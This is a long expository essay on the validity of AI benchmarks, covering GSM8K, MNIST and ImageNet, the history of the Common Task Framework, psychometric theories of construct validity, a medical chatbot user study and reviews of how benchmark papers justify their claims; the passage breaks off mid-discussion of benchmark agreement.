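# The validity of AI benchmarks and the normative criteria they leave out

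## What a benchmark is and how benchmarks came to organise AI research

An AI benchmark is a standard test, made up of a set of problems and a rule for scoring the answers, that people use to compare AI models. The problems may be photographs to label, sentences to translate, bugs to fix or exam questions to answer. Researchers cite benchmark scores to show that a new method works, companies quote them when they release a model, and regulators have begun to require evaluations that can include benchmarks. Much of what the public hears about models' capabilities, and some of what it hears about their safety, is based on these scores.

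### The parts of a benchmark

In their philosophical study *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) distinguish four parts of a benchmark. A learning problem specifies what the model has to predict. A standard dataset contains items with reference answers and is split into a training set and an evaluation (or test) set. A metric turns the model's performance into a number. A public leaderboard ranks models by that number.

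MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998, has all four in a simple form. The problem is to identify the digit in a small greyscale image. The usual version has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, and the metric is the share of test images that a model gets wrong. For several years the computer scientist Yann LeCun kept the leaderboard on a personal website. *Fairness and machine learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) reprints a snapshot from February 1999, with a plain linear classifier at 12.0% error and the best neural network at 0.7%. Current methods get about 99.87% of the digits right, which leaves almost no room for improvement, a state researchers call saturation.

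### What a score estimates

A score is an average. Write $f$ for the model, $x_i$ for the $i$-th test item, $y_i$ for its reference answer and $\ell$ for the penalty that the metric assigns to a single answer. With $n$ items, the model's empirical error is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

When an answer can only be right or wrong, $\ell$ is 0 or 1 and the empirical error is the share of wrong answers. Accuracy, the figure most leaderboards show, is one minus that share.

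Nobody much cares about those $n$ items for their own sake. The quantity of interest is the expected error,

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\big[\ell(f(X),\, Y)\big],$$

which is the average penalty over the whole population of items $(X, Y)$ that the test items came from. It is the error rate one would find with an endless supply of fresh items. No one can observe it, and the empirical error serves as an estimate.

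Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify treating the estimate as a good one. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. The items must be independent draws from one distribution. There must also be enough items for the average to settle near its long-run value, by the law of large numbers. These conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. Some reuse of test data is tolerable, but it widens the error margins and so requires larger test sets.

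Even when all three hold, the estimate covers new items of the same kind and nothing further.

### GSM8K taken apart

The step from score to claim is short for handwritten digits but longer for language models. GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a good benchmark to examine because it is simple, popular and comparatively well made. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, uses it as its worked example. The review divides it slightly differently, into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and the claim that people make from the result.

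*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark for multi-step mathematical reasoning. Nobody can observe that reasoning directly, so the team used performance on grade-school word problems to stand for it, a choice known as operationalisation. In one problem, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model must find the total (72). The benchmark has about 8,500 such problems, each taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Contractors wrote the problems, other contractors solved them, and the team checked quality by comparing the answers. It estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain an error that breaks them, so a model that solved every sound problem could still lose a percentage point or so.

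The metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if the model's final number equals the reference answer. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching, alone or with other metrics. It is attractive because a script can do the scoring and the result leaves no room for dispute. But the script checks only the final answer, and Cobbe and colleagues point out that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning. Exact match counts these solutions as correct, even though the benchmark is meant to test reasoning.

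The name "GSM8K" also leaves much of the testing procedure unspecified. Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator, while *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* had models do the arithmetic themselves. When Cobbe and colleagues trained one of their smaller models to give the final answer without writing out the steps, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. A published score therefore depends on how the model was trained and questioned, as well as on the model itself.

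People then use the score to support a claim about the model. Saying that it "solves most grade-school word problems" stays close to the test, while saying that it "can reason" goes further, even though GSM8K's creators offered the dataset as a probe of "informal reasoning ability". Bean and colleagues accept GSM8K as a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics but ask for more clarity when scores are interpreted as evidence of logical reasoning. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the quality in question.

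GSM8K can also be checked against the three statistical conditions, of which size is the easiest to check. The test set has 1,319 problems, according to *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026). For a model that gets 90% of them right, the standard 95% confidence interval is about 1.6 percentage points either way, so a lead of half a point over another model may well be luck. Readers of a leaderboard would seldom know this, because leaderboards rarely report error bars, as Church and Hestness (2019) observe in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*.

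The requirement of a single distribution is harder to apply, because there is no register of all school word problems from which to draw a sample. Hired writers produced these problems from a varied set of prompts, so strictly speaking the score estimates performance on other problems those writers might have produced under the same instructions. Those problems are probably close to what a schoolteacher would set, but that is a judgement about content that the formula does not account for.

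GSM8K's problems may not be independent of the data that language models train on, because they have been on the public internet since 2021 and the models train on text from it. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested models on 1,205 newly commissioned problems, called GSM1k, which were matched to the originals in difficulty and kept private. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new set. The models more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to show larger drops (a rank correlation with an r² of 0.36), which suggests that they had partly memorised it. Even so, the worst affected models still solved new problems. *Excess Separability* (2026) cautions that a gap like this could also arise if the new problems were harder in some respect that nobody had matched. The correlation makes memorisation a likely cause of some of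 the drop, but it leaves a lot unexplained.

### From demonstrations to leaderboards

AI researchers usually date their field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. For roughly three decades afterwards, they had no generally accepted way to tell whether they were making progress. One exception was Bill Highleyman, who set out many of the principles of benchmarking in a 1959 thesis on recognising handwritten characters and mailed the data to other researchers. Specialists in document search also had shared tasks from the 1960s. Freiesleben and Zezulka retell a more typical episode from 1966, in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set a group of students to build "a significant portion of a visual system" in a single summer.

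Much of the money came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Senior language-technology researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remember this funding as "patient money", with no deliverables attached; people showed their work with toy demonstrations. Kenneth Church, who was a graduate student in the late 1970s, recalls in his survey with Hestness that evaluation "was not a thing" then. Without evaluation, reviewers at the main conference in computational linguistics gave high marks to papers from their own school of thought and low marks to the others.

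The boom of those years ended in disappointment and cuts. In the mid-1980s Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, revived funding by promising sponsors regular measurement. For a speech-recognition programme that began in 1986, he had the US standards institute, now called NIST, create and curate shared datasets, and he judged the programme by results on them. One of these datasets was TIMIT, which contains recordings of 630 speakers reading ten sentences each. A prototype came out on CD-ROM in December 1988, already divided into training and test portions. Fred Jelinek at IBM promoted the same idea, which became known as the Common Task Framework. Liberman (2016), in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, defines a common task as one in which researchers compete openly, using shared training data and a formal quantitative metric.

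Church's explanation for the scheme's success, which Barocas and colleagues quote, is partly political. The scheme was "glamour-and-deceit-proof", so a sponsor disappointed by earlier promises could risk starting a programme and then keep funding it as scores rose. The scheme also changed how researchers worked. Those who had objected to being tested twice a year began testing their own systems every hour, making small changes and keeping those that raised the score.

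Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says that AI's poor performance on DARPA's 1987 speech benchmark helped cause an AI winter, a long slump in funding. But Barocas and colleagues, and Church, who was there, place the slump earlier. They describe Wayne's evaluations as a response to the winter and a way out of it, at least for speech and language research.

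The method spread unevenly. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of datasets online. Many machine-learning researchers soon adopted it because it let them compare their results with earlier ones. Church recalled that evaluation sections in language research papers went from unusual in the early 1990s to standard ten years later. One interviewee recalled that DARPA's attitude was "show me the metrics" after Anthony Tether became its director in 2001.

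The most famous benchmark result came from ImageNet, a yearly competition held from 2010 to 2017 in which programs assigned photographs to 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred dog breeds. Interest in neural networks had dwindled in the 1990s, partly because a rival technique did as well on digit-recognition benchmarks. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat the other ImageNet entries by about 11 percentage points, and deep learning became the dominant approach in computer vision. The best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015.

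Statistics textbooks advise researchers to keep the test set hidden and use it once, at the end. Machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet and ran tens of thousands of evaluations on them, using the results of each to develop the next model. By the textbook standard this should not have worked, and in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". His defence of them is based on how they rank models. When a team rebuilt the ImageNet test set using the original method, the models did 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. So in image classification, researchers could use a leaderboard to judge fairly well which method was better, but could not rely on it to predict how often that method would be right on other pictures.

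Developers train language models on huge crawls of the web, so the people who run a test often cannot tell what the model has already seen. Because one model can attempt almost any task, test makers now bundle many tests into suites and combine the results. MMLU, for example, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order of the leading models. Freiesleben and Zezulka find it ironic that researchers now cite benchmark scores to support sweeping claims about general intelligence, since DARPA turned to benchmarks to get away from such claims and towards narrow problems with checkable answers.

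### Who uses the scores, and for what

Developers use scores to decide which version of a model to keep working on. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) adds that people sort models by score into "safe" and "unsafe" before using them.

Benchmarks are older than modern AI and, according to *More than Marketing?* (2024), began as aids for choosing computer hardware. In the late 1980s each vendor published whichever figures it liked. SPEC, a consortium founded in 1988, got vendors to report comparable ones, which were speed-ups over a reference machine on a range of applications, combined into a single average. A buyer who cared about one application could still look up its result. Someone choosing a language model today has a similar need, usually to know whether it can do a particular job in a particular organisation. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) notes that the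 term "capability evaluations" covers both this question and a different one that developers and regulators ask, whether a system is safe to deploy.

Benchmark rankings reach journalists and investors. Chief executives recite MMLU scores to shareholders, and according to Hardt, an underdog's win on reasoning benchmarks shook stock markets worldwide. Regulators deal with evaluation because the law requires it. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", including a duty to evaluate the model for systemic risks. Evaluators must use appropriate technical tools to establish whether a model has these capabilities.

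All these people see the same number but need different things from it. Suppose a model gets 95% of school word problems right. This is a descriptive finding, and more test items or cleaner data would make it more accurate. Whether 95% is good enough is a normative question, which more items cannot settle. A teacher who drafts exercises with the model and checks each one can tolerate one error in twenty. A pupil who cannot spot the wrong answers is worse off, and the average does not show whether the errors fall mostly on problems in that pupil's second language.

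*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) works through this for the AI Act's accuracy requirement. Setting an acceptance threshold means deciding how far a model may fall short of an ideal one. Someone has to choose the comparison, such as an average human or a stricter standard, and decide whether the model must meet the threshold for every relevant subgroup or only for the population as a whole. Freiesleben and Zezulka draw a related distinction between interpreting a score and acting on it. A rule for acting on scores needs a separate argument that it reflects what is at stake in the decision, is fair across groups and has no bad systemic effects. Someone can interpret a score accurately and still act on it in a way that is not justified.

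The two questions are not fully separate, since taking a plain average is already a choice to treat every error as equally bad. But they call for different kinds of answer, often from different people. Under the AI Act, organisations largely judge for themselves what level of accuracy suits their use. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* acknowledges that this flexibility is useful but warns that it also leaves room for harmful choices.

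## Validity as the warrant for moving from a score to a claim

On its own, a benchmark score supports an estimate of how a model would do on more items of the same kind. Claiming that the model can reason, or that the public can safely rely on it, requires further support. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they wanted to infer qualities they couldn't observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety, from answers to test questions. They call this further support validity, and they have disagreed for about seventy years over what it consists of.

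### Constructs that get their meaning from a network

In the early 1950s a committee of the American Psychological Association had to recommend what researchers should investigate before anyone published a psychological test. Its main innovation was construct validity, which two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Some tests, they noted, can be checked against an outside measure. An employer who has applicants manipulate blocks, for example, cares only whether the scores predict something that matters at work. Anxiety and intelligence have no such outside measure. Cronbach and Meehl called a quality of this kind a construct, "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

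Cronbach and Meehl (1955) used an invented example to explain how to validate a test of a psychological construct. Scores on a test, X, correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation is enough for a tester who only wants to predict sweating. But if the tester says that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition instead, and more evidence becomes relevant. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

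Cronbach and Meehl called the whole set of expected relations a nomological network, an interlocking system of laws that connect constructs to one another and to things people can observe. A construct gets its meaning from its place in this network. As the network grows, a test can become more trustworthy than the standard first used to check it. For example, people once judged heat by touch. They found that a column of mercury expanded roughly in step with what they felt, but more consistently, and kinetic theory later explained why. People now trust thermometers over touch, the original standard.

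On this account, researchers who present a benchmark as a test of reasoning must first say how reasoning relates to other abilities, then check whether models' scores fit those relations. The scores should correlate with scores on other tests of reasoning (convergent validity) and much less with scores on tests of unrelated qualities (discriminant validity). The people who use the benchmark must also accept the proposed relations. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. Two researchers who disagree about whether reasoning requires sound intermediate steps have the same problem with GSM8K, and more data will not resolve their disagreement.

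### Attributes that cause scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought that psychologists had put too much weight on meaning and correlation. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. A mercury thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because a rise in temperature makes the mercury expand.

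Two benchmarks might rank models in the same order simply because both reward larger models, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that either measures reasoning. To satisfy the causal definition of validity, researchers would have to show that the model has something that deserves the name "reasoning", and that a model with less of it would have scored lower for that reason.

### Interpretations that need an argument

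Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service wrote in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of the meaning of a test's scores and of the actions people base on them, not of the test itself. So "Is GSM8K valid?" is an incomplete question until someone says what the scores are meant to show.

Messick names two ways an interpretation can fail. A test may leave out important parts of the construct, which he calls construct under-representation, or its scores may depend on something unrelated to the construct, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance. The irrelevant factor can make a test too hard, as when a poor reader fails a test of subject knowledge because of the wording. It can also make a test too easy, as in Messick's example of a reading passage that some candidates already know well. A language model trained on the test items has the same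 advantage on a larger scale.

The measurement theorist Michael Kane turned this view into a method. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as a chain of four inferences, called scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. For GSM8K, these would be that the script marks answers correctly, that performance on these problems carries over to similar ones, that it also carries over to the homework pupils actually bring, and that a tutoring program should therefore be allowed to run unsupervised. Each inference needs its own evidence, and strong evidence for one does not make up for weak evidence for another.

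### Which account suits claims about language models

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues for applying Cronbach and Meehl's account to claims that a language model has some capability. Freiesleben argues partly by ruling out alternatives. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, rather than to behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers who study models' internal workings have found mechanisms for narrow things such as the location of Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge and addition, but nothing as broad as "reasoning". Freiesleben still finds it too restrictive to stop ascribing capabilities to models altogether, because talk of capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do.

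The objection to Messick and Kane is different: their account explains how to support an inference about reasoning but gives little help in working out what reasoning is. Kane accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them. People who hear that a model "reasons well" expect what they would expect of a person, including a decent memory and some general knowledge. A network makes those expectations explicit, so researchers can test them.

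Freiesleben gives an example using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading model of human cognitive abilities. The theory has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and a general factor at the top. Researchers would begin with reasoning tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 or solving a logical syllogism. They would build a benchmark for each task and check that it agrees with other benchmarks of the same task. A weighted average of the task scores would give each model on the leaderboard a reasoning score. Finally, they would test the predictions that reasoning scores rise with working-memory scores and are unrelated to emotional intelligence.

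This proposal has two advantages over current practice. Nobody could write a single set of word problems and call it a reasoning test, and the claim that a benchmark measures reasoning could be shown to be false. But the proposal has several problems, some of which Freiesleben concedes.

According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, even psychologists seldom use nomological networks to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Freiesleben replies that a model can easily be put through dozens of tests, which is hard to do with the same group of people. This addresses the shortage of data, but good theory is still scarce.

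Correlations between benchmarks are also weaker evidence than they look, because they are computed across models that are far from independent. Many models train on overlapping text, and some are modified versions of others. Newer and larger models also tend to be better at almost everything, so almost any two benchmarks will correlate. This makes convergent evidence easy to find and discriminant evidence hard to find.

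Freiesleben admits that applying a human theory to language models is "a non-trivial assumption", and defends it as a way of keeping technical terms close to their ordinary meanings. But when theory and data conflict, researchers have to decide whether the benchmark is bad or the theory does not fit models. Some studies suggest, for instance, that models can combine very high reasoning scores with very low working memory. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first. If researchers revise the theory instead, the meaning of "reasoning" for models moves away from its meaning for people, which weakens the reason for starting with the human theory.

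Reynolds (2026) raises a further objection in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. Suppose the network holds up, and a model's score is good evidence of legal reasoning ability. That does not show that the relation still holds once a company builds the model into a product that searches case law, or that lawyers will catch the product's mistakes. These claims are about different objects and need separate evidence.

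People who use a word like "reasoning" for a model should explain what the word implies, and Freiesleben's case shows that a network is a good way to do this. It does not show that the network account is the only theory of validity we need, because deciding whether to use the model also takes an argument of Kane's kind. Freiesleben largely allows for this, noting that the accounts may be complementary and that the network account would benefit from the other tradition when the focus shifts to the legal and ethical implications of scores.

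### The argument written out

In their earlier joint work, Freiesleben and Zezulka followed Messick and Kane, and put the argument from score to claim in one line:

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

Here $M(F)$ is the measured performance of a set of models $F$, $A$ is a set of additional assumptions, and $I$ is the inference someone wants to draw. The arrow means that the inference follows logically from the measurement and the assumptions together. Any inference will follow if one assumes enough, so the hard part is finding out whether the assumptions are true.

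They divide that work into four steps: stating the intended inference exactly, listing the assumptions that would make it valid, collecting evidence for and against each assumption, and narrowing the inference to what the evidence supports. For ImageNet, the last step means keeping the claim that higher-ranked models tend to classify images better and dropping any claim about their error rates on other images.

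The assumptions are of several kinds, beyond the statistical ones that link a score to the expected error.

*Content validity* is the assumption that the items and the scoring rule adequately represent the construct. ImageNet gives each picture one label, although roughly 20% of its pictures have several plausible ones. To compensate, its competition let a program make five guesses per picture. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a program could answer "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" and get full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer. Another could get no marks for answering with two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, although all five are plausible labels for a picture of a dog sitting in a street.

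*External validity* is the assumption that a result holds on other data, on other tasks or in real use. This assumption fails for ImageNet's error rates.

*Predictive validity* is the assumption that scores predict something outside the test, as the employer hopes the block test will. Somebody has to choose what the scores should predict, as Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022) observe in *Making Intelligence*, so predictive validity is not purely technical.

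*Consequential validity* concerns the effects of using the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka define it more narrowly than most, as a match between the benchmark and what a decision-maker needs. Their example is WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasts. A neural network called GraphCast beat a leading conventional forecasting system on several of the benchmark's measures, but it may still be the wrong choice for someone planning electricity supply. The standard measures often penalise missed storms too lightly, and GraphCast does not estimate the uncertainty of its forecasts, which planners need to know. A planner might also want a metric that penalises overestimating sunshine more than underestimating it, since a power shortage costs more than a surplus.

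It is tempting to establish each assumption in a separate study and then add the studies up. Reynolds explains why this can fail, in a formula where $\mathrm{Warr}(C)$ means that there is enough evidence for an inference $C$:

$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

Two inferences can each be well supported without being well supported in sequence. The first may end with a claim about a bare model answering exam questions, while the second begins with a product whose output a professional reviews. The two studies may share little beyond the term "legal reasoning". Vendors of legal research tools cited how the tools worked when advertising them as free of hallucinations (invented statements or sources), but a later evaluation measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

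### Four levels between an idea and a number

Checking content validity requires a definition to check the items against. The position paper *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes how to get one, using a four-level scheme borrowed from political science. The background concept is everything people mean by a term. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, which states how the concept connects to things people can observe. The measurement instruments are the tools used to measure it, such as classifiers, scoring rules and instructions for human raters. The measurements are the numbers these tools produce.

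Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every notion of what demeans it. To systematise it, researchers might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and draw on sociolinguistics for patterns that mark demeaning text, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. They then define the extent of demeaning text in an answer as the number of times these patterns occur. To build the instrument, they must decide who will count the patterns. Sociolinguists are good at spotting them, members of the groups bring their own experience, and crowdworkers cost less but need more training. Finally, the researchers apply the instrument to a sample of a chatbot's answers to obtain the measurements.

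The levels help because faults at different levels need different repairs. People with disabilities whom the team consults may object that the list omits the habit of calling them "inspirational". This is an objection to the definition, so better raters would not resolve it. A software bug that drops one pattern from the total is a fault in the instrument, which the team can fix without changing the definition. Someone who cannot read code can still debate the definition if it is written down.

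The move from a benchmark score to a claim often has no warrant. Wallach and colleagues find that AI researchers tend to go straight from a broad background concept to a measurement instrument, without first defining the concept precisely. In mathematics, one benchmark starts from "problem-solving abilities" and another from AI's potential contribution to mathematical research, yet people use both as tests of mathematical reasoning.

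### From exam questions to medical advice

We can follow all four steps in medicine because researchers have tested both ends of the argument. MedQA, the most widely used benchmark of medical question-answering, takes its multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, where the pass mark is about 60%. Suppose a company's model scores 90% and the company wants to claim, "This model can safely advise patients."

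The sentence is too vague to test because it does not specify which patients or complaints it covers, whether a doctor checks the advice, or what the alternative is. One precise version would be that adults who consult the model at home about new symptoms choose the right level of care at least as often as similar adults who use their normal sources, and miss no more emergencies. This claim is about what people do after talking to the model, which a score on exam questions does not measure.

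The second step is to list what would have to be true for the score to support the claim. The questions must cover the skills that advising involves (content validity). The model must do as well with a worried person's own description as with a tidy case summary (external validity). Models with higher scores must lead people to better decisions (predictive validity). The scoring must also treat missing a brain haemorrhage as much worse than sending someone with a cold to a doctor (consequential validity, in Freiesleben and Zezulka's sense), whereas a plain percentage counts the two errors equally.

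A human candidate for a medical licence has examined real patients under supervision, so nobody relies on the written exam to show that the candidate can take a history. A model that passes the exam has no such record. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) compared popular medical benchmarks with real clinical data and reported significant gaps in construct validity.

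The most direct evidence comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Andrew Bean, who led the study, also led the review of 445 benchmarks. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

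The team then assigned participants at random to one of four groups. Three groups each used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and people in a control group used whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions behind the choice. The team collected 600 responses per group. It also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

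| | Models alone, average | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, well below their rate when given the full text. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the team read closely, the person's first message left out important details. The second loss, at least as large, came between what the model mentioned and what the person finally wrote down. Part of the difficulty was that only about a third of the conditions the models suggested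 were correct, and users had to pick them out. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and the models' scores on them were largely uncorrelated with how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. When a language model played the patient in place of the participants, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but its results showed no relation to which scenarios real people found hard. Peh and colleagues cite another study, outside medicine, in which a model's accuracy alone did not predict the accuracy of a person working with it.

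The study has limits. The team collected the data between August and October 2024, and current models are far stronger. Participants read about symptoms they did not have, so they lacked a real patient's fear but also a patient's knowledge of how the pain felt. A newer model that asks better questions might close much of the gap. The company in the example would have to show this by testing the model with people, because even a perfect MedQA score would not measure either loss of information.

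The remaining step, the fourth, is to narrow the claim. A high MedQA score supports the claim that a model can answer exam questions about these conditions. Together with the tests of the models alone, it also supports the claim that the 2024 models could usually name a relevant condition when given the whole case. It does not support the claim that a model can safely advise patients, and for those three models the trial is evidence against that claim.

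### Whether consequences belong to validity

Suppose the company advertises its exam score anyway, and someone is harmed by relying on the model. Measurement theorists disagree about whether this harm counts against the validity of the score or only against the company.

Messick treated the consequences of using a test as a matter of validity. Judging whether a test does its job well means looking at what happens when people use it. Messick regarded consequences as part of the evidence about what scores mean, and did not want a separate category of "consequential validity". *Consequences of Test Interpretation and Use* (Messick, 1998) again treats them as validity evidence.

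In *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, Jacobs (2021) argues that operationalising a construct changes how people understand it, which is probably the best argument for the view that validity includes a test's consequences. Teachers whose pupils face an important test start teaching to it, which education researchers call washback. Similarly, if developers treat exam scores as the measure of medical competence, they will train models for exams, and "medically competent" may gradually come to mean "good at exams". The test has then changed what it was supposed to measure, so a validity study that ignores its effects is out of date. There is also a practical argument that if consequences fall outside validity, the people who build a benchmark can declare it valid and leave its effects for others to examine, which perhaps nobody will do.

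On the other side, Borsboom and colleagues' definition makes validity a question of fact. Differences in the attribute either caused the differences in scores or did not, and later uses of the scores cannot change that. For example, a sound benchmark might show that a chatbot gives worse medical answers in Swahili than in English, and the company might respond by closing the Swahili service, leaving some people without their best source of advice. If that harm makes the benchmark invalid, it becomes difficult to say that the company made a bad decision based on a correct measurement, and possible to dismiss an accurate result because it is unwelcome. Freiesleben adds that once validity includes every ethical and practical effect of a test, it is hard to tell where anyone has established it.

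Messick's position is less exposed to this than it first appears, because it separates two sources of harm. Messick treats harm as a measurement problem when it arises because a test leaves out part of the construct or picks up something irrelevant, and as a problem of social policy when it follows from an accurate description. The Swahili case therefore depends on whether the answers or the benchmark's translations were bad. The harm to the patient is a measurement problem, because the exam left out the conversation that safe advice depends on.

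Washback remains a hard case because using an accurate test can make it inaccurate. Even developers who accept Borsboom's definition therefore have a reason to keep checking a benchmark's effects for as long as people use it. For decisions, the choice of label matters less than the dispute suggests. When the inference $I$ is an action, such as releasing a medical chatbot to the public, it cannot follow from measurements and factual assumptions alone. The set $A$ must also include a premise about which outcomes are acceptable and for whom, and someone has to give reasons for that premise.

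## What tests of existing benchmarks have found

A claim based on a benchmark score rests on assumptions that need evidence. Some researchers have reviewed the papers that introduce benchmarks to see which assumptions their makers checked. Others have run many models on many benchmarks to see whether the scores behave as they would if the benchmarks measured what their names suggest.

### What benchmark papers report

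The review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues takes the first approach. The team started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. A keyword search of titles and abstracts narrowed these to 2,189. The team then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove articles that were off-topic or presented no benchmark results, which left 522. Human reviewers read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an existing one.

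Twenty-nine specialists answered a fixed list of questions about papers in their own fields. A second reviewer independently answered the same questions for 46 randomly chosen papers. Agreement between reviewers averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, this would mean giving the same answer about 76% of the time. Because agreement was only moderate, the figures below are better read as rough proportions.

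| What the paper does | Share of 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Offers some evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Compares it with benchmarks of similar things | 35.2% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compares it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, meaning that the term has several rival definitions or no clear one. Combined with the share of benchmarks that gave a definition at all, this means that about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that was both written down and widely accepted. Definitions were often contested in benchmarks for alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. The reviewers gave "harmlessness" as an example.

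The choice of test items was often weak too. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a question in plain English. In 12.3%, the makers took all their items from easily available data. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on its problems would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

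The review examines what authors wrote about their benchmarks, and a benchmark may be sound even if its authors never argued that it was. But the 53.4% figure is generous, because it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it stops at 2024, so it cannot show whether newer benchmarks are better documented. The low rate of statistical testing is still hard to excuse, because error bars take almost no work to compute once the scores exist.

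### Whether tests of the same thing agree

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) analyzed scores from running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. The models came from 31 families, and the open ones ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size). The team labeled each benchmark with the concept it claims to test, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal of harmful requests. If the labels are accurate, scores on benchmarks with the same label should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with scores on benchmarks with other labels (discriminant validity).

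The team had to drop eight benchmarks before comparing anything. Four could no longer separate the best models from the middling ones. On the other four, scores depended more on how a model formatted its answer than on whether the answer was right. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, asked for a single word, but the reference answers to 52 of the 1,000 questions were two-step routes between rooms, such as "west north". Forty-seven models scored zero on all 52 questions.

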